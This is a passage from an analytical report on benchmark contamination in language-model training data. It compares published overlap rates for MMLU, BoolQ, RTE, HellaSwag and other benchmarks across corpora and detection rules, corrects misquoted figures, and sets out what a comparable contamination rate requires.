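| MMLU | Llama 2's | Whole item | Runs of 50 or more tokens | 20%; 80% | 15.5%; 10.9% |
| MMLU | Common Crawl, through Bing | Question with correct answer | Share of words | 75% | 29.1% |
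| MMLU | The Pile; DCLM-baseline; January crawl | Question | 50-character strings | 80% | 13.2%; 27.7%; 13.5% |
| MMLU | Samples of C4; FineWeb-Edu | Whole item | Run of 13 words | One run | 0.4%; 1.4% |
| MMLU | Web search results, 2026 | Question, plus correct answer | 8-grams | Over 30% | 13.8% |
| MMLU | None (GPT-4's answers) | A hidden wrong option | Exact wording restored | – | 57% |
| BoolQ | GPT-3's; FLAN's; GLaM's | Whole item | Run of 13 words | One run | 59.8%; 23.1%; 92.1% |
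| BoolQ | Llama 3's | Whole item | Runs of 8 tokens | Unpublished | 96% |
| BoolQ | C4 | One field, not named | Exact copy | Whole field | 2.4% |
| BoolQ | C4; OSCAR; the Pile; RedPajama | All inputs, in one document | Exact copy | Every field | 0.00%; 3.05%; 0.00%; 0.03% |
| BoolQ | Samples of C4; FineWeb-Edu | Whole item | Run of 13 words | One run | 3.1%; 11.3% |
| RTE | GPT-3's; FLAN's; GLaM's | Whole item | Run of 13 words | One run | 7.6%; 33.9%; 54.9% |
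| RTE | C4 | First sentence; second sentence | Exact copy | Whole sentence | 6.0%; 10.8% |
| RTE | C4; OSCAR; the Pile; RedPajama | Both sentences, in one document | Exact copy | Both sentences | 0.20%; 0.17%; 0.13%; 67.47% |
| HellaSwag | GPT-3's; FLAN's; GLaM's | Whole item | Run of 13 words | One run | 1.5%; 34.5%; 19.8% |
| HellaSwag | Llama 2's | Whole item | Runs of 40 or more tokens | 20%; 80% | 26.4%; 8.4% |
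| HellaSwag | Llama 3's | Whole item | Runs of 8 tokens | Unpublished | 85% |
| HellaSwag | Common Crawl, through Bing | Context with correct ending | Share of words | 75% | 12.4% |
| HellaSwag | The Pile; DCLM-baseline; January crawl | Context | 50-character strings | 80% | 0.0% in all three |

The 57% for GPT-4 comes from testing the model rather than searching any text, but collections of contamination figures often include such results.

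### Pairs that isolate one cause

Most rows in the table differ in several columns, but in each pair below, the researchers changed one thing and kept nearly everything else the same.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Benchmark | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Exact copies of both sentences in one document | RTE | 0.13% in the Pile, 67.47% in RedPajama |
| Corpus | 50-character strings, 80% threshold | SQuAD | 2.8% in the Pile, 40.1% in DCLM-baseline |
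| Corpus | 50-character strings, 80% threshold | MMLU | 13.2% in the Pile, 27.7% in DCLM-baseline |
| Corpus | Run of 13 words, samples of similar size | BoolQ | 3.1% in C4, 11.3% in FineWeb-Edu |
| Threshold | Llama 2's data, runs of 50 or more tokens | MMLU | 15.5% at 20%, 10.9% at 80% |
| Threshold | Llama 2's data, runs of 40 or more tokens | HellaSwag | 26.4% at 20%, 8.4% at 80% |
| Threshold | DCLM-baseline, 50-character strings | HellaSwag | 34.1% at 20%, 0% at 80% |
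| Part checked | FLAN's corpus, run of 13 words | SQuAD2 | 99.1% for any part, 0.04% for question and answer |
| Part checked | C4, exact copies | QNLI | 53.6% for the sentence, 1.8% for the question |

Changing only the corpus can raise a benchmark's contamination rate from almost zero to two thirds of its items. RTE's rate is about 500 times as high in RedPajama as in the Pile, most likely because RedPajama contains copies of part of the dataset. SQuAD's rate also varied from 1.5% to 33.0% across six monthly crawls under the same rule.

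The threshold matters for benchmarks with many partial matches. In Llama 2's data, raising it from 20% to 80% removes about two thirds of the flagged HellaSwag items but less than a third of the flagged MMLU questions, most of which match almost completely. For the harder part of ARC in DCLM-baseline, the same change lowers the contamination rate only from 34.5% to 34.1%. The minimum match length can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues found that lowering it from ten tokens to eight doubled PIQA's rate.

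For SQuAD2 and DROP, the part checked matters far more than the corpus, which moved their rates by about six percentage points at most.

The choice of rule matters most when a corpus holds only fragments of a benchmark, such as the Wikipedia article a passage was taken from. Most rules will detect a complete copy of the dataset, because it includes the passage, question and answer. A high rate under a strict rule, such as RTE's in RedPajama, is therefore much better evidence of a copied dataset than a high rate under a lenient one.

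Rules can also be compared on C4, though less exactly. A search of the whole corpus for exact copies of a BoolQ field flagged 2.4% of the items. The 13-word rule flagged 3.1% in a sample of at most a million documents, a small part of C4. It would probably flag many more on the whole corpus, so the difference between the rules is probably larger than the difference between the published figures.

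### Gaps with several possible causes

Other large gaps have no single explanation. OpenAI reported 93% contamination for DROP with GPT-3 and about 21% with GPT-4, but between the two it changed the corpus, the contamination rule and possibly the part of each item it searched. Running the GPT-4 rule on GPT-3's corpus would show how much of the difference comes from the rule, but OpenAI has not published such a test.

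MMLU's reported contamination rate is 0.6% in GPT-4's training data and 29.1% in Common Crawl. This gap is also hard to explain, because the rules for counting contamination, the text searched and any filtering by OpenAI could each account for it.

Some pairs of rates are harder to compare than they appear. OpenAI and Google used nearly the same rule, but HellaSwag's rise from 1.5% to 34.5% may reflect OpenAI's filtering of GPT-3's corpus, and BoolQ's rise from 23.1% to 92.1% may reflect how the researchers prepared the items. SQuAD's 0% rate in Llama 3's data depends on the threshold Meta chose.

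Searches that report similar rates may also have flagged different questions. Searches of the Pile, the January crawl, Llama 2's data (at the lower threshold) and the web in 2026 each flagged between 13% and 16% of MMLU, but they used three different rules. If two searches each flagged a random 14% of MMLU, only about 2% of all its questions would be in both groups (0.14 × 0.14).

### Figures that change when quoted

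*CLEAN-EVAL*, which proposes rewording test items to make leaked copies less useful, lists "dirty rates" for GPT-3 on five benchmarks. The next table compares them with OpenAI's counts.

| Benchmark | Rate in *CLEAN-EVAL* | Flagged items | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 75.8% | 1,955 of 3,270 | 59.8% |
| PIQA | 89.9% | 526 of 1,838 | 28.6% |
| RTE | 71.4% | 21 of 277 | 7.6% |
| CB | 100% | 4 of 56 | 7.1% |
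| COPA | 100% | 3 of 100 | 3.0% |

The figures in the second column are GPT-3's accuracy on the flagged items. COPA's 100% means the model answered all three correctly. The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI's table lists the score on "dirty" items and the share of clean items, but not the share of dirty items. *CLEAN-EVAL* also attributes the figures to text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model that it dates to 2021, although OpenAI published the audit in 2020.

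The paper's 94.4% for Llama 2 on MMLU is likewise an average within the "dirty" group, not a rate for the benchmark. *CLEAN-EVAL* infers from this figure that Llama 2's training data included MMLU from the start, although Meta's counts show long matches for only 11% to 16% of the questions. The paper's experiments don't depend on these figures, because the researchers themselves leaked the test items, either in the prompt or through further training.

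A survey table by Singh and colleagues appears to contain the same error. It gives a contamination range of 89% to 93% for GPT-3 on PIQA and DROP. The 93% is DROP's flagged share, but the 89% matches GPT-3's score on PIQA's flagged items. The table correctly gives the estimated gains as three points for PIQA and seven for DROP, but the PIQA gain is inconsistent with a flagged share of 89%. GPT-3 scored 10.6 points higher on PIQA's flagged items than on its clean ones, so a three-point gain implies a flagged share of about 28%, while a share of 89% would imply a gain of more than nine points.

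The same table gives GLaM's highest rate as 99.66%, although Google flagged every StoryCloze item. The table's ranges for Llama 2 and FLAN agree with the original counts. It also lists the match length and threshold for most models, which shows that the rates come from different methods.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, from May 2026, quotes four rates without that information:

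- "Up to 45%" for contamination across popular language models. This matches the rate for C-Eval in Li and colleagues' search of the web, which did not examine any model's training data.
- "Over 90%" for some benchmarks in the GPT-3 audit. These were reading benchmarks, whose passages matched without their questions.
- "Over 16%" for MMLU in Llama 2's data. The counts give 15.5%, and only at the 20% threshold.
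- "Up to 91.8%" for multilingual benchmarks, with no corpus or rule.

The second and third figures concern different benchmarks, and Meta's rule required a match of at least 50 tokens while OpenAI's required 13 words, so they don't show that contamination fell sharply between 2020 and 2023. The paper proposes releasing benchmarks in an encoded form that models can answer but not learn from. This proposal assumes only that leaks are common, so the imprecise figures do little to weaken it, but they become a problem when other papers copy them.

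### The CONDA database

The organisers of CONDA, a 2024 workshop on data contamination, set up a public database to collect contamination figures in one place and invited anyone to submit evidence. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero et al., 2024) describes the database as of 23 June 2024. It had 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 91 evaluation datasets and 42 corpora or models. The report's abstract mistakenly gives 91 as the number of corpora and models. The totals for contaminated and uncontaminated cases, 432 and 144, add up to 576, ten more than the number of entries.

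Each entry lists the corpus or model, the dataset, and a percentage for each of the training, development and test sets. It also records whether the evidence comes from a search of the data or a test of the model. Contributors had to supply their evidence or cite a paper that did, and other people could discuss a submission before the organisers accepted it. The entries don't list the match length, the threshold or the part of the item checked, so readers have to look for these in the linked discussion or the original paper. Sainz and colleagues call the evidence "hardly comparable" and advise users to check how each figure was produced.

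Their summary counts any rate above 0% as contamination, so the list for FLAN includes both Winogrande, at 0.2%, and DROP, at 99.4%. The online entries give the percentages, but the printed lists and charts don't distinguish low rates from high ones. The charts also depend on what people chose to submit. GPT-3 has the most contaminated test sets of any model, with 24, partly because OpenAI published results for so many benchmarks. A model would have none listed if neither its developer nor outsiders had reported any results.

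The labels in such a collection can also be wrong. The report describes the FLAN entries as cases for models trained on FLAN's instruction data, but the FLAN researchers had searched their model's pretraining corpus. Those rates would not apply to another model trained on the same instructions. The database also lists 32 contaminated test sets under RedPajama's second version. Many are test sets that Elazar and colleagues looked for in the first version, so the version label may be wrong.

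Sainz and colleagues planned to keep the database open and add new models and datasets. The database is useful as an index to the original studies, but averaging or ranking its percentages would mix figures that differ in all the ways described above.

### The proposal that developers report overlap

Zhang and colleagues want developers who publish benchmark scores to also publish the overlap between training and test data, or else release the training data. They compare this with the expectation that statisticians publish confidence intervals. They prefer the term "train-test overlap" to "contamination" because overlap isn't always harmful.

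Nine of the 30 developers they reviewed met this standard. Three of them, Writer, Alibaba and Apple, did so only after the researchers had contacted them. Of the other 21, 20 had published no analysis, and Google had not described its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro in enough detail. The review covered results from before September 2024.

Figures that meet the standard aren't necessarily comparable. Apple qualified because it had filtered its training data against 12 of its 24 benchmarks, which Zhang and colleagues accept as implying a contamination rate of zero. Alibaba used two rules for its Qwen2 model. It removed a training text if at least 13 tokens also appeared in a test item in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other, and made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two texts. To build a clean test set, it then excluded every item that shared a run of 13 consecutive tokens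 with the remaining data. The second rule can exclude items because they overlap with text that the first rule kept.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also drafted a common procedure. The developer runs a public program on its private training data and calculates overlap scores for each test item. Outsiders, who don't see that data, use the scores to calculate and publish a rate for each benchmark. The program looks for runs of 13 tokens and scores the question and the reference answer separately. An item has "possible overlap" if there is any match, and "likely overlap" if at least 80% of the tokens match in both the question and the answer.

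This would remove many of the differences in the first table, but the second category doesn't suit short answers. The answer to the invented lighthouse question, "1871", is too short to contain a run of 13 tokens, so the item could never count as "likely overlap", even if the corpus contained a complete copy. For multiple-choice questions, the program joins all the answer options, so a web page that lists them in a different order might not match either.

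Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest in the procedure, but it did not spread widely. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives. Almost all the developers they dealt with were willing to share scores for individual items, though without identifying the items. Outsiders could not use such data to check whether two corpora contain the same questions.

Later releases do not share one format. The developers of Olmo 3 released their training data, which meets the standard most directly. In 2026, K2-Horizon's developers published counts of matches and removed documents for each benchmark, but these can't be converted into a share of test items.

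### What a comparable rate needs

Two published rates can be compared only if both come with the following information:

1. The corpus, with its version and date, and whether the search covered all of it or a sample. It should be clear whether the developer had already removed benchmark text.
2. The version and split of the benchmark, and the number of items searched.
3. The part of each item that the search looked for, and whether the parts had to occur in the same document.
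4. The unit and length of a match, the treatment of capitals and punctuation, and any allowance for mismatches.
5. The threshold, preferably with the rates at other thresholds. Singh and colleagues suggest a plot of the estimated performance gain against the share of flagged items as the threshold changes.
6. The number of distinct items flagged, as well as the percentage. For reading benchmarks, the number of distinct passages is also necessary.
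7. The results of reading a sample of the matches, including how many contained the answer.

The last item matters because identical rates can come from very different text. Zhang and colleagues looked at overlaps with the Pile and found an actual MMLU algebra question about normal subgroups. For HumanEval, the matches included a standard definition of a prime number and a list of the words for the digits.

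OpenAI's 2020 audit of GPT-3 gave the match length, the split and the number of flagged items for every benchmark, so the misquoted rates can be corrected. Many later reports give less of this information. Meta's table for Llama 3 gives only percentages and score gains. Without the thresholds, readers cannot tell whether its 85% for HellaSwag refers to items copied almost in full or to items that share only a few common phrases with the training data.
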